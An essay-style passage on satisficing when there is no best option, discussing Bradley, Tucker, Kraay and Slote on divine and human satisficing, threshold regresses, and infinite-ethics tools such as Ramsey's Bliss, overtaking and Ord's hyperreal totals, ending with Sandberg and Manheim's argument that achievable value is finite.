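Both fixed thresholds and thresholds near the supremum escape Rubio's paradox by breaking the norm he calls No Worst. They permit any option above the threshold, even when it is the worst one left. They obey Sen's norm, because removing options never lowers the value of those that remain and never raises the supremum. They differ in what they permit when we add options. If the supremum rises from 1 to 2, an option worth 0.999 is still above a fixed threshold of 0.9 but is no longer near the supremum.

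### Settling for less when more is free

The philosopher Michael Slote defends satisficing by appealing to moderation. Someone might turn down an afternoon snack or a second dessert because she feels no need for it or is satisfied as she is. According to Kraay, Slote thinks that people who habitually optimise lack spontaneity and self-sufficiency. Charity provides a similar case for moral satisficing. *Satisficing*, a short introduction to the idea, points out that donating 50% seems obviously better than donating 5%, but common sense doesn't require the larger donation.

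These examples are less helpful than they look. A donor who gives 50% has much less left for herself, which is an ordinary reason to give less. Someone who feels no need for a second dessert may not be missing much. The person naming a number, by contrast, gives up something she wants and saves nothing by doing so.

Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every satisficing moral theory he formulates permits people to prevent a better outcome by bringing about a worse one. Suppose that saving ten people is good enough, and that a lifeboat is about to save twelve. If someone deliberately sends the boat back early so that it saves only ten, the outcome is still good enough, so the theory permits her action even though two people die and nobody gains.

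Some satisficers reply that a person may fall short of the best only if the best would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this doesn't solve the problem, and an example may show why. If saving fourteen people would cost the woman her arm, she has an excuse not to do it. But a theory that then allows her any good enough outcome still allows her to cut the number saved from twelve to ten.

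The blog post *Satisficing by Effort* (2011) accepts Bradley's objection to thresholds of value and proposes a threshold of effort instead. On this view, a person is morally required to make only so much effort, and up to that limit she must do as much good as she can. Leaving the boat alone takes no effort and saves two more people than interfering, so she must leave it alone.

The proposal even works for the woman who feeds people by typing a number, if typing takes effort. If she has no duty to type for more than an hour, and she can type one digit a second, she should type 3,600 nines. But this works only because the limit on effort gives her a best option. If she could enter any number just by thinking of it, she would again be unable to follow the instruction to do the most good she can.

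Bradley's objection is weaker when there is no best option, because any theory that permits an option must then permit people to pass over better ones. But it still has some force. Suppose the display already shows 1,000 years and she turns it down to 900 for no reason. A threshold of 500 permits this, yet it seems a plain mistake. A satisficer could add a rule against exchanging a better outcome for a worse one, but then whether she may end up with 900 years depends on what the display happened to show first.

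### Whether the lack of a best is a reason to settle

Turning down an improvement because it would require giving up too much else seems quite different from turning it down because one already has enough. Tucker distinguishes them by what the person aims at. In "motivated submaximization", she aims at as much of some good as she can get but takes less because of a competing consideration. For example, she might choose what is best for her family over what would do the most good overall. In satisficing, strictly speaking, she aims at a lesser amount purely for its own sake and chooses an option because it provides that amount.

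On this definition, someone who stops because of the downsides of continuing is not satisficing. Nor is someone who is content with a moderately good afternoon because she knows this attitude will give her the best life overall. Tucker thinks that settling for less is easy to defend only when there is a reason for it, and that most arguments for settling without a reason really support settling with one.

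Tucker also thinks that the lack of a best option can itself be the reason. Suppose a genie will give someone any level of welfare she asks for. If she wants her life to be as good as possible, the best way to pursue that aim is to ask for some very high level, even an arbitrary one, since that is far better than turning the genie down. Many philosophers agree, but Roy Sorensen holds that without a best option, whatever she chooses is irrational.

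Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, doubts that the lack of a best option is the right kind of reason for choosing an option when a better one is available. Such a reason is supposed to be independent of the good being pursued and to count against pursuing it further, as concern for one's family can count against promoting the general welfare. But the lack of a best option is only a fact about how the options rank in terms of that same good. He also finds it odd that a rational being should aim at the most good when it knows there is no maximum.

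Tucker could avoid the worry about irrational aims by saying that she aims at more rather than less. That aim makes sense in an endless series, but it always favours the higher number, so it can't explain why she stops.

Kraay's other worry is more serious. There is no best number whether she names 1 or a billion, so if that justified stopping at a billion, it would also justify stopping at 1. The lack of a best number does explain why we can't criticise her merely for leaving a better option behind, since she has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't settle which number she should name. Her reason for preferring a billion to 1, like Thor's for preferring world 888 to world 777, is equally a reason to go higher.

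The missing reason to stop is much easier to find if value has a ceiling. If she has reached 0.999999 and all further gains would total less than 0.000001, a trivial consideration, such as wanting to get on with her day, may outweigh them. Without a ceiling, if every year adds as much as the last, the same consideration would have to outweigh another trillion years.

### Good enough for a perfect being

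Kraay argues that several well-known replies to Rowe rely on satisficing, usually without saying so. The Howard-Snyders' Jove picks at random from the acceptable worlds, and Timothy O'Connor's God may create any infinite collection of good enough universes. Bruce Langtry, who is explicit about satisficing, argues that a correct moral theory should imply that someone facing an endless series of better and better outcomes ought to choose a good one. The theory therefore shouldn't also imply that they ought to reject each good outcome, or that some other choice would be a morally better act.

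Langtry's last step is doubtful. A theory can imply that we should choose some good outcome and that no particular choice among them is wrong, while still implying that some of those choices are better than others. Most people think giving 5% to charity can be permissible even though giving 50% is better.

Kraay claims only that nobody has shown that God could satisfice, not that he couldn't. Simon's reasons for satisficing don't apply to a being with unlimited knowledge and power. Slote's don't apply either, since nobody thinks that God would show moderation by creating a much worse world when he could create a better one just as easily. Slote and others also argue that it can be rational to choose an option that is worse from one legitimate point of view because it is better from another. But the theists in this debate hold that God may choose an objectively worse world, not just one that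 is worse from some point of view.

Kraay's strongest point is that even a successful defence of human satisficing might not show that an unsurpassable being could satisfice. He uses Slote's example of a fountain of youth that gives people more life and happiness the closer they stand to it, where there is no closest position. Slote holds that some distances are reasonable to choose, though less than ideally rational because one could have stood closer. A reasonable choice is good enough for an ordinary person, but an unsurpassable being can't be less than ideally rational, so showing that God's choice was permissible wouldn't show that such a being could have made it.

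Slote's example leaves out how fast the benefits grow. If standing *d* metres away is worth 1/(1 + *d*), someone one millimetre away has about 0.999 of a possible 1. If it is worth 1/*d*, she has 1,000 and could double it by moving half a millimetre closer. Her choice is much easier to accept as ideal in the first case, although by Slote's reasoning both choices fall short.

Tucker replies that these theists appeal to motivated submaximization, not satisficing, because their God wants the world to be as good as possible and settles for less only because there is no best world. He adds that going beyond duty requires a sacrifice, and that God would sacrifice nothing by choosing a better world. He also thinks that naming a very high number can be perfectly rational, and notes that few theorists distinguish being rational from being perfectly rational. Kraay answers that some volunteering goes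 beyond duty without making the volunteer worse off, and that most theorists ignore perfect rationality because they are thinking about humans.

Kraay also argues that this reply begs the question. A countervailing consideration, in Tucker's sense, is one that actually justifies taking less. For God, it would have to justify this so completely that he remained unsurpassable, which is what Rowe's side denies. The charge is fair against anyone who uses the reply to refute Rowe. It is a weaker objection to Tucker's own paper, because he mainly wanted to show what the theists' replies assume.

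In the later paper *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing*, Tucker (2021) uses a definition to close the gap between permissible and perfect. He calls an act rational for God when it is worthy of being chosen by an absolutely perfect being. If satisficing is rational for God in this sense, it is good enough for him. But showing that it is rational is then just as hard as showing that a permissible choice is good enough.

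### Raising the threshold

Suppose the person naming a number adopts a threshold of 1,000 years. She could have set it at 2,000 without giving anything up, and been sure of a better result. The same is true of 2,000 and every higher threshold. Kraay raised this objection against the Howard-Snyders' list of acceptable worlds, and Rowe made a related one when he credited Thor with a higher standard. She now has to choose among thresholds instead of numbers, and if she looks for a threshold that is good enough, she will need another threshold to judge it by.

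Langtry's account of which worlds are good enough faces this problem. He proposes that a world is good enough if it isn't disappointing and is abundantly better than worlds that only just avoid being disappointing. Kraay complains that this isn't very substantive. The proposal also leaves us to decide how much better counts as "abundantly" better, and whatever amount we choose, we could have required more.

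The regress is less serious when value has an upper limit. If that limit is 1, repeatedly raising the threshold from 0.99 can never improve the outcome by more than 0.01. Without a limit, each of infinitely many increases in the threshold could guarantee another thousand years.

Nobody sets a moral threshold in the way that a government sets a speed limit. If 1,000 years really is enough, a stricter standard would be mistaken even if it led to better results. The regress therefore doesn't prove that every threshold is too low. But something has to make it true that 1,000 years is enough and 999 isn't. The ranking of the options can't do so, because the series continues above 1,000 exactly as it does above 999.

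### Vague thresholds

Perhaps there is no exact threshold, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. Naming 1 is clearly not enough and naming a number with a thousand digits clearly is, but for some numbers in between there is no definite answer.

A satisficer who thinks that permission depends only on the number needs something like vagueness to avoid a sharp threshold. If some positive whole numbers are definitely permissible and the rest are definitely not, there must be a lowest permissible number, because every non-empty collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member. Vagueness lets her deny that every number is either definitely permissible or definitely not.

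But vagueness doesn't explain why the unclear region lies where it does. We could instead ask for a number with at least a million digits, and allow some vagueness about that too. Words like "tall" and "heap" get their rough boundaries from the people and piles we usually come across, but an endless series has no typical number to set a boundary. Every number has finitely many numbers below it and infinitely many above it, so no number is high compared with the rest of the series. A number of years can be high compared with an ordinary human life, but that threshold comes from human life rather than from the series.

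### Thresholds based on what people are due

Tucker proposes that the threshold for a creature's life depends on what that creature is due. He distinguishes two sorts of reason. A requiring reason makes it irrational to do anything else unless something counts against it, while a merely justifying reason makes an act rational without making the alternatives irrational. On his view, God has a requiring reason to bring every life up to the threshold, but his reasons to improve it beyond that are merely justifying.

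Tucker wants a threshold that is both principled and demanding. Being worth living is a principled threshold, since lives worth living differ in kind from lives that aren't, but a life barely worth living seems too little for God to aim at. Flourishing is more demanding, but a flourishing life seems to differ from a merely good one only in degree. Tucker instead proposes "full goodness", which a life has if it contains all the good it ought to contain. Humans are deprived of something if they lack sight, but not if they lack omniscience. Tucker also imagines a whole human life with one unit of pleasure and no pain. It seems bad even with respect to pleasure and pain, which he explains by saying that humans ought to have more pleasure.

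This is the best answer to the regress, because the threshold depends on what kind of creature someone is and not on the list of options. Making the list longer gives God no new requiring reason. There is a reason for the threshold to be roughly where it is, though its exact level may still be unclear. Tucker suggests that we might be due one unit of pleasure at each moment but not a trillion, which leaves a wide range in between.

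Some claims about what people are due cannot supply a threshold. One of the Howard-Snyders' sorting principles rules out any world where people's lives are not as happy and fulfilled as they could be. If happiness has no limit, the principle rules out every world with people in it.

Full goodness is also a standard for lives, and Tucker notes that God's reasons to improve the world as a whole might work differently. The simplest way to improve a world is to add another good life, and merely possible people don't seem to have a claim to exist. Kraay quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who holds that we can't wrong someone who never exists by not creating them. If so, everyone gets what they are due in a world with ten fully good lives, just as in a world with ten billion, and a threshold based on people's claims doesn't determine how many lives are enough.

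The woman at the machine has the opposite problem. Infinitely many hungry people already exist, all with an equal claim to food. Whatever number she types, she leaves infinitely many of them unfed, so she can't reach a threshold that requires her to feed them all.

### Permission without a single correct line

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen defends drawing arbitrary lines. He suggests that God's purposes may require some suffering even if there is no minimum amount that would serve them, in which case God has to draw the line somewhere. Tucker illustrates this with a legislature that wants to deter armed assault. Van Inwagen thinks that for any penalty that deters people, a slightly smaller one would too. The legislature still has to choose a penalty, and it would be silly to fault it for choosing ten years instead of ten years less a day.

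The example shows that people can be entitled to set a threshold even though no particular threshold is correct. But a legislature has a reason to stop somewhere, because if it keeps shortening the penalty by a day, the penalty will eventually deter nobody. The person naming a number has no such reason, because she can keep adding years forever without making anything worse.

We could instead say that permission depends on how someone chooses as well as which option she takes. Suppose a woman wants to feed as many people as she can, and types a very large number because she has to type something. We have no complaint against her, even if an equally conscientious person would have typed a larger one. We would have a complaint if she typed the same number because she didn't care about anyone beyond it. On this view there is no lowest permissible number, because one person may be blameless and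 another at fault for typing the same one.

This seems right about blame, but it gives a conscientious person little help in deciding when to stop typing. She already wants to feed as many people as she can.

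## Futures whose total value is infinite

The person naming a number can't find a best one, but she can tell that a billion years is better than one. If futures have no end, we may not be able to compare them even this way by adding up their value. Suppose there will be infinitely many generations of the same size. In one future every generation has a welfare of 1, and in another every generation has a welfare of 2. Both totals, 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + …, are infinite. By this measure the two futures are equally good, although every generation is better off in the second.

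If we count infinity as a value, then all futures with an infinite total are equally good, and they are all best, because no total exceeds infinity. Suppose every generation in an endless series has a welfare of 1. Raising the first generation's welfare to a million would not change the total, and neither would reducing the first thousand generations' welfare to 0. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the future contains infinite value, then total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, seems to imply that no action open to us is better than any other.

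Believing that humanity will probably die out doesn't avoid the problem, because even a one in a million chance of an infinite total has infinite expected value. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) adds in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the expected length of the future can be infinite even if the future is certain to end. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks towards 0, so extinction is eventually certain. But the expected number of centuries we survive is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite.

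We could compare average welfare per generation instead of the total. The averages are 1 and 2, so the second future ranks higher, as it should. But the first future's average would still be 1 if its first thousand generations had no welfare, because a loss that affects only finitely many generations doesn't change the average.

### Ramsey's Bliss

Economists usually keep such totals finite by discounting later welfare. If each generation counts for 1% less than the one before, the 1s add up to 100 and the 2s to 200. But people a thousand generations from now would count only about 1/23,000 as much as we do. Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting "ethically indefensible" and found a way to avoid it.

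Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that the nation goes on forever with the same population and the same capacity for enjoyment, and that its rate of enjoyment has a ceiling because economic causes alone could never raise it beyond some finite level. As the nation gets richer, its enjoyment may reach a maximum, or it may approach a limit without reaching it. Ramsey called either level Bliss, so Bliss can be an unattained supremum. He added up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of Bliss, rather than enjoyment itself, and looked for the plan that minimizes this sum.

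Suppose Bliss is 10 and a plan gives successive generations enjoyment of 9, 9.5, 9.75 and so on. The shortfalls are 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, which add up to 2. Under a second plan, the shortfall starts at 2 and falls to a quarter of its previous value each generation. These shortfalls are 2, 1/2, 1/8, …, which add up to 2⅔. Total enjoyment is infinite under both plans, but the first is better because its total shortfall is smaller. A nation that stays at 9 forever falls short by 1 in every generation, so its total shortfall is infinite and it does infinitely worse than under either plan.

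The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a simple argument for how much to save. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 and spend £200. Spending £200 gives it an enjoyment of 3, compared with 8 at Bliss. If it saves £1 less this year, it will need another 1/300 of a year to save the same amount, so it will reach every later stage 1/300 of a year late. In effect, it swaps 1/300 of a year at Bliss for 1/300 of a year at its present level, and so loses 5/300, or 1/60, of enjoyment. On Ramsey's figures, spending one more pound adds about 1/60 to its enjoyment, so the gain and the loss balance.

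So there can be a best plan even when the total value of the future is infinite. But the method works only for plans that approach Bliss fast enough for their shortfalls to have a finite sum. If the shortfalls are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, welfare approaches Bliss but the sum is infinite. Doubling every shortfall also gives an infinite sum, so comparing the sums doesn't show that the second plan is worse. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, describes Ramsey as ranking only an "eligible" set of plans and treating the rest as clearly inferior. This doesn't help when no available plan is eligible. Ramsey's method also doesn't cover futures that get better by adding people, because he held the population constant.

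### Overtaking

In 1965, Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker separated the question of whether a total is finite from the question of whether there is a best plan, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). Von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion compares running totals. For each of two futures, we add up all the welfare from the start until some date, and then we move the date later. If one future has the higher running total at every date from some point onwards, it is better. (Von Weizsäcker's own version requires only that it never falls behind after that point.)

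The future with 2s overtakes the future with 1s immediately, and its lead grows forever. An endless series of 1s also overtakes a series that begins with a 0 and continues with 1s, although its lead stays at 1. The criterion agrees with Ramsey's method when the shortfalls have finite sums. It also ranks the plans that his method couldn't, since shortfalls of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … leave a nation further ahead at every date than shortfalls twice as large. The criterion also works when welfare has no ceiling. For example, welfare levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on overtake any series that stays at the same level.

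But even if we can compare plans, there may be no best one. Suppose a cake of size 1 never goes stale, and the welfare of each period is the square root of the amount people eat in it. Eating the whole cake in one period gives a total of 1, while sharing it equally over 4 periods gives 4 × √(1/4) = 2. In general, sharing it equally over *n* periods gives *n* × √(1/*n*) = √*n*, so spreading the cake more thinly always raises the total. But each period's share shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, so these plans converge on the plan of never eating any cake, which has a value of 0. Upper semicontinuity rules out this kind of sudden drop in the limit.

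The cake can also be shared unequally over infinitely many periods. If the share in period *n* is proportional to 1/*n*², people eat about 61% of the cake in the first period and never finish it. Their total welfare is infinite, because the square roots of the shares are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have an infinite sum. This plan overtakes every plan that shares the cake equally over a fixed number of periods, though it takes about 200,000 periods to overtake equal sharing over 100.

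The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the cake example to the mathematician David Gale and gives a general argument that no plan for dividing the cake over infinitely many periods is best. Each additional bite adds less welfare than the last, so we can improve any plan with two unequal shares by evening them out. A best plan would therefore have to give every period the same share. But the only equal share a finite cake can provide forever is nothing, which is the worst plan.

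Discounting would give us a best plan, but that plan would neglect later people. If each period counts for 1% less than the one before, it is best to eat about 2% of the cake in the first period and then reduce the amount by about 2% each period. A thousand periods later, people get less than a ten-billionth of the cake.

Koopmans found a similar problem in a model of economic growth. When he compared welfare per person, so that a large generation counted for no more than a small one, there was a best plan even without discounting. When he gave weight to the size of the population, there was no best plan, because it was always an improvement "to delay still further" the time when people enjoy the benefits of an initial sacrifice.

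Suppose, for example, that the population doubles every generation and everyone alive today gives up one unit of consumption. They invest it so that it grows as fast as the population, so whichever generation spends the proceeds can give one unit to each of its members. If people wait ten generations, 1,024 times as many will benefit. If they wait eleven, 2,048 times as many will. Waiting another generation is always better, as with the EverBetter Wine, but if every generation waits, nobody ever benefits.

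Koopmans concluded that if a population grows forever, there seems to be no way to give equal weight to everyone who will ever live. He suggested that mathematics limits which ethical principles we can apply to an endless future. But his results show only that equal weights can leave us without a best plan. To conclude that we must discount later people, we would also have to assume that an acceptable ethical view always picks out a best plan, and someone who thinks there may be no best future can reject that assumption.

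### Impartiality and improvement

It seems not to matter which generation gets which level of welfare, so rearranging the levels should make a future neither better nor worse. Economists call this principle anonymity. It also seems that a future is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, a principle called strong Pareto. Ranking futures by total welfare satisfies both principles if there are finitely many generations, but no ranking satisfies both if there are infinitely many.

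Suppose welfare alternates from one generation to the next forever: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. If we raise the second generation from 0 to 1, we get 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. One generation is better off and none is worse off, so the new future should be better. But both futures contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can turn one into the other by rearranging the generations. If rearrangement makes no difference, they are equally good. We therefore have to give up either full impartiality or the principle that every such improvement makes a future better. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024), a survey of the field, traces the main impossibility results to this tension.

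A common compromise is to be impartial only about rearrangements of finitely many generations. Swapping the first generation with the hundredth then makes no difference, but moving all of them might. Overtaking fits this compromise and counts every improvement, but it leaves some pairs of futures unranked. Consider two futures called Odd and Even:

| | Welfare of each generation | Running total |
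|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … |
| Even | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, … |

Odd is ahead after every odd-numbered generation and Even is ahead after every even-numbered one, so neither overtakes the other. If no other futures are available, both are maximal and neither is best.

Such pairs are typical in one sense. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* summarises a theorem by the economist William Zame about futures in which each generation's welfare can be anything from 0 to 1. If a ranking is impartial even in the limited sense, then for almost all pairs of these futures, in a technical sense of "almost all", it ranks neither above the other. To see why this happens with overtaking, suppose we pick all the welfare levels at random. One future's lead over the other then rises and falls like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and the lead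 will almost certainly switch between the two futures infinitely often.

This is less worrying than it sounds, because the futures we choose between are not random. If a policy makes generations better off on average by a fixed amount, its lead will tend to grow and it will usually overtake the alternative. But a better rule can't settle every comparison. Ord reports that the economists Zame, Lauwers and Dubey have shown that any ranking that counts every improvement and is impartial about finite rearrangements either leaves some pairs unranked or depends on the axiom of choice. This axiom guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving a way to construct them, so nobody could write the complete ranking down.

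Giving each future a number is even harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a numerical measure must give later generations less weight if it counts every improvement and is continuous, meaning roughly that it assigns similar numbers to similar futures. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* describes a later theorem which shows, without assuming continuity, that no measure using real numbers can both count every improvement and be impartial even about finite rearrangements.

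### Hyperreal totals

Ord avoids this theorem by using the hyperreal numbers, which can also be used to assign each of Jove's worlds an infinitesimal chance. He represents the total value of a future by the list of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + … the list is 1, 2, 3, …, which represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω. For 2 + 2 + 2 + … the list is 2, 4, 6, …. Every entry is twice as large, so the total is 2ω. If the first generation has 0 and all the others have 1, the list is 0, 1, 2, …, and the total is ω − 1.

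Like the surreal numbers that Rubio uses, the hyperreals obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If we add 7 units of welfare to any one generation, however remote, the total goes up by exactly 7.

Infinite totals can also differ by more than any finite multiple. Ord discusses the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 suggestion that a civilisation with a finite supply of energy might have infinitely many years of conscious experience if it hibernated for longer and longer between periods of activity. Suppose it is awake only in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By year 1,024 it will have been awake for 11 years. Ord estimates that such a future may have a value of around log(ω), which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. If we had only one infinity, we would have to call this future as good as one in which the civilisation flourishes every year.

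Hyperreal totals therefore break the tie among infinitely good futures, but they bring back the original problem. If it is always possible to add one more happy life to some generation, a future worth ω is worse than one worth ω + 1, which is worse than one worth ω + 2, without end. Doubling everyone's welfare as well would give more than 2ω, but that future would not be best either. Whether there is a best future still depends on what is possible. If the population is fixed and no generation can have a welfare above 10, no future is better than one in which every generation has 10, which is worth 10ω.

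A set of real numbers with an upper bound always has a least upper bound, or supremum, but a set of hyperreals with an upper bound may not. Suppose the available futures have the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, all of them finite. The infinite hyperreal ω is an upper bound for this set, but so are the smaller infinite numbers ω − 1, ω/2 and log(ω). Subtracting 1 from an infinite number always leaves an infinite number, so, as Ord notes, there is no least infinite hyperreal. The set therefore has no supremum, so we can't tell someone choosing among these futures to get within a small distance of the supremum. We can still compare particular infinite values. For example, ω is half of 2ω.

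Another drawback is that continuity fails, at least if we use only ordinary probabilities. Suppose we can choose between a certain future worth 50 and a gamble that yields a future worth ω with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. If *p* is 0, the certain future is better. If *p* is any ordinary positive number, however small, the gamble has infinite expected value and is better. The two are equally good only if *p* is the infinitesimal 50/ω. Ord thinks we could reasonably either give up continuity or allow infinitesimal probabilities.

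This also means that a tiny chance of an infinitely good future is better than any finite benefit. Ord calls this implication fanatical and doesn't claim to have a solution, but his best guess is that the solution lies in how much morality can demand of us. A small gain for every future generation might be better than a large gain for our own, but we might still be permitted to choose the large gain. Unlike the person naming a number, we would then be settling for less to avoid a real sacrifice.

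### The order of addition

A more basic objection is that hyperreal totals depend on the order of addition. Suppose a world contains infinitely many happy people, each worth 1, and infinitely many miserable people, each worth −1. If we count two happy people for every miserable one, the total is about ω/3. It is about −ω/3 if we count two miserable people for every happy one, so the same people seem to make up either an infinitely good world or an infinitely bad one.

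Ord replies that no theory that counts every improvement can treat all rearrangements as equally good, and the future of alternating 1s and 0s shows that he is right. He also describes a case in which the arrangement seems to matter, involving two universes with infinitely many planets. In the first, 99% of the people on each planet are happy and 1% are miserable. In the second, the proportions are reversed. We can pair the happy people in one universe with the happy people in the other, and the miserable with the miserable, with nobody left over. Most of us would still say that the first universe is better, and adding up welfare planet by planet gives the same answer.

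The reply is fairly convincing for generations, because they are ordered in time. It is less convincing for people scattered across space, where we have to choose a place to begin. Suppose planets form an endless line, with happy planets worth 1 each to the right of some point and miserable planets worth −1 each to the left. If we start at the tenth happy planet and work outwards equally in both directions, the total comes to 19, but if we start at the tenth miserable planet, it comes to −19. So whether this universe is good or bad on balance depends on where we begin, and nothing about the universe determines where that should be. Ord concedes that his method requires a privileged starting point and would need much more work before we could apply it to a physically realistic universe.

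Relying on the order of time also causes a problem. If generations have welfare levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on, inserting an empty period at the start changes the series to 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which lowers the total by ω. Yet the same people may live the same lives, only one period later. Ord answers that taking one unit of welfare from every generation would produce the same series and would clearly make things worse. That is true, but a list of welfare levels by date doesn't show whether anyone has lost anything or has merely lived later. We could track people instead of dates, but Ord says he can't see how to apply his method to an infinite set of people as such.

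The order of addition also affects the value of gambles. In the lottery that gives 2ⁿ years if a coin first lands heads on toss *n*, the expected value added up toss by toss is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω. Ord instead goes through the possible numbers of years in order. Only 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute anything, so the running total after 1,024 years is 10, and the expected value is about log₂(ω). Even this smaller value is greater than any possible prize in the lottery. Someone who traded a guaranteed future of that value for a ticket would be certain to regret it, which Ord counts as a disadvantage of his approach.

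### The choice of an ultrafilter

Odd and Even raise a further difficulty, because their running totals don't determine which of them has the higher hyperreal value. To construct the hyperreals, mathematicians divide all the sets of places in a list into "large" sets and "small" ones. One number is greater than another if its list has the greater entry at a large set of places. A set that leaves out only finitely many places must be large, and so must any set that contains a large set. The places that two large sets have in common must also form a large set. If we split the list into two sets of places, exactly one of them must be large. A collection of large sets that obeys these rules is called a free ultrafilter.

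The rules imply that either the odd-numbered places or the even-numbered places form a large set, but they leave open which. Odd is better than Even by 1 if the odd-numbered places do, and worse by 1 if the even-numbered places do. The choice makes an infinite difference when the generations have welfare levels of 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. The running totals are then 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, and the value of the future is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) mentions this underdetermined choice as one of the new problems that come with Ord's proposal.

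Picking an ultrafilter would give every future a definite value and let us rank every pair. But we would have no good reason to favour Odd over Even, and we couldn't specify which ultrafilter we had picked, because constructing one requires the axiom of choice. If the continuum hypothesis (a standard assumption about the sizes of infinite sets) is true, all the ultrafilters give number systems with the same structure, but the value of a particular future can still be positive in one system and negative in another.

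Ord prefers to accept a claim as definitely true only if it holds for every ultrafilter. Odd and Even then remain unranked, and it is indeterminate whether the future with levels 1, −2, 3, −4, … is good or bad. But we can still say that adding 7 units to one of its generations would make it better by exactly 7. This seems the right response, though hyperreal totals then rank futures exactly as overtaking does and leave the same pairs unranked. Ord says that overtaking is probably simpler for anyone who only wants a ranking. His totals are useful for measuring how much better one future is than another, or for evaluating a gamble between them.

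He also suggests averaging over the ultrafilters. Intuitively, half of them would favour the odd-numbered places. The average of ω/2 + 1/2 and −ω/2 is 1/4, which is also the value several older methods assign to 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …. Averaging would also make Odd and Even equally good, which seems sensible. But nobody has yet worked out how to define the average.

Ord's method is also limited to futures whose parts have finite values, so it doesn't directly apply to Climenhaga's world, in which each life is infinitely good. If we extended the method in the obvious way, infinitely many generations worth ω each would have a total value of ω × ω, or ω². But 1 + 3 + 5 + … also has a total of ω², since the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A future in which every generation has finite welfare would then be as good as one in which every generation has infinite welfare, even though every generation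 is worse off in the first.

A common reason for discounting later welfare or giving value a ceiling is that we couldn't otherwise handle infinite totals. Ord argues that enough of the theory works to undermine this reason, though he doesn't claim that the theory is finished. Both measures also change how we compare finite futures. If value has a ceiling, for instance, one more happy life can't add the same amount no matter how many others there are. Ord thinks it would be rash to accept such changes just to avoid infinities. That is a good reason not to adopt a ceiling for mathematical convenience, but someone may have other reasons for thinking that value has one.

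## Whether achievable value has a ceiling

The value a civilisation can achieve could have a ceiling because physics limits what anyone can do, or because there is a limit to how good any world could be. A physical limit might give us a best achievable future even if better worlds are possible. But a limit on value itself might not give us a best future, because there could always be another future closer to the limit.

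### Finitely many histories

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that only a finite amount of value is within our reach unless current physics is badly wrong. In outline, the argument is:

1. We can affect only a finite region of the universe.
2. A finite region with finite energy has only finitely many states that anyone could tell apart.
3. Life and thought will last for only a finite time, and so pass through finitely many states.
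4. So we can bring about only finitely many histories.
5. If we can rank those histories completely and transitively, at least one of them is best.

The region we can affect is finite because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Most galaxies are receding so fast that a ship travelling at the speed of light would never reach them. By Sandberg and Manheim's figures, we can observe objects up to about 46.5 billion light-years away but can reach only those within 14.5 billion. The number of states this region can be in is also finite because of the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a sphere of a given size and energy can hold. Sandberg and Manheim calculate a limit of 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe. Each bit doubles the number of possible states, so the number of states has about 2.5 × 10¹²¹ digits.

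The available time is finite because matter eventually decays and black holes evaporate, leaving only isolated particles. A system also needs some minimum time to move from one distinguishable state to another, so it can't fit infinitely many changes into its last moments. Dyson suggested that a hibernating civilisation could avoid this limit by using less and less energy as space cooled. Sandberg and Manheim reply that accelerating expansion would keep space very slightly warm. Correcting errors in memory and computation would then always use energy, and a finite supply would run out.

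Growth has to slow down long before any of this happens. An economy growing at 2% a year would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger after 100,000 years, roughly the time it would take to settle the Milky Way at the speed of light. Sandberg and Manheim imagine converting the whole mass of the galaxy into 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, each producing a million dollars of value a year from the start. Over those 100,000 years, that would be an annual return of only 0.08% on everything humanity could invest today. The volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually outpaces that.

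### Whether finite physics makes value finite

The argument assumes that value depends only on states that someone could tell apart. If physics is continuous, there may be infinitely many states that differ too slightly for any instrument to detect, and some might be slightly better than others. Sandberg and Manheim answer that we can act on a value only if we can represent it or compare it with others, which takes memory and computation. This shows that only finitely many values can guide our decisions, not that only finitely many exist. But if the remaining improvements are too small for anyone to notice, including the people whose lives they improve, the lack of a best future would hardly matter.

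Completeness, which requires that any two histories be comparable, is a larger assumption. Sandberg and Manheim find the philosopher Ruth Chang's case against incomparability convincing, and add that a partial ranking would not make value infinite. That is true, but a partial ranking can have no best history. If the ranking is transitive, we can be sure only that at least one of the finitely many histories is maximal, meaning that no other history is better.

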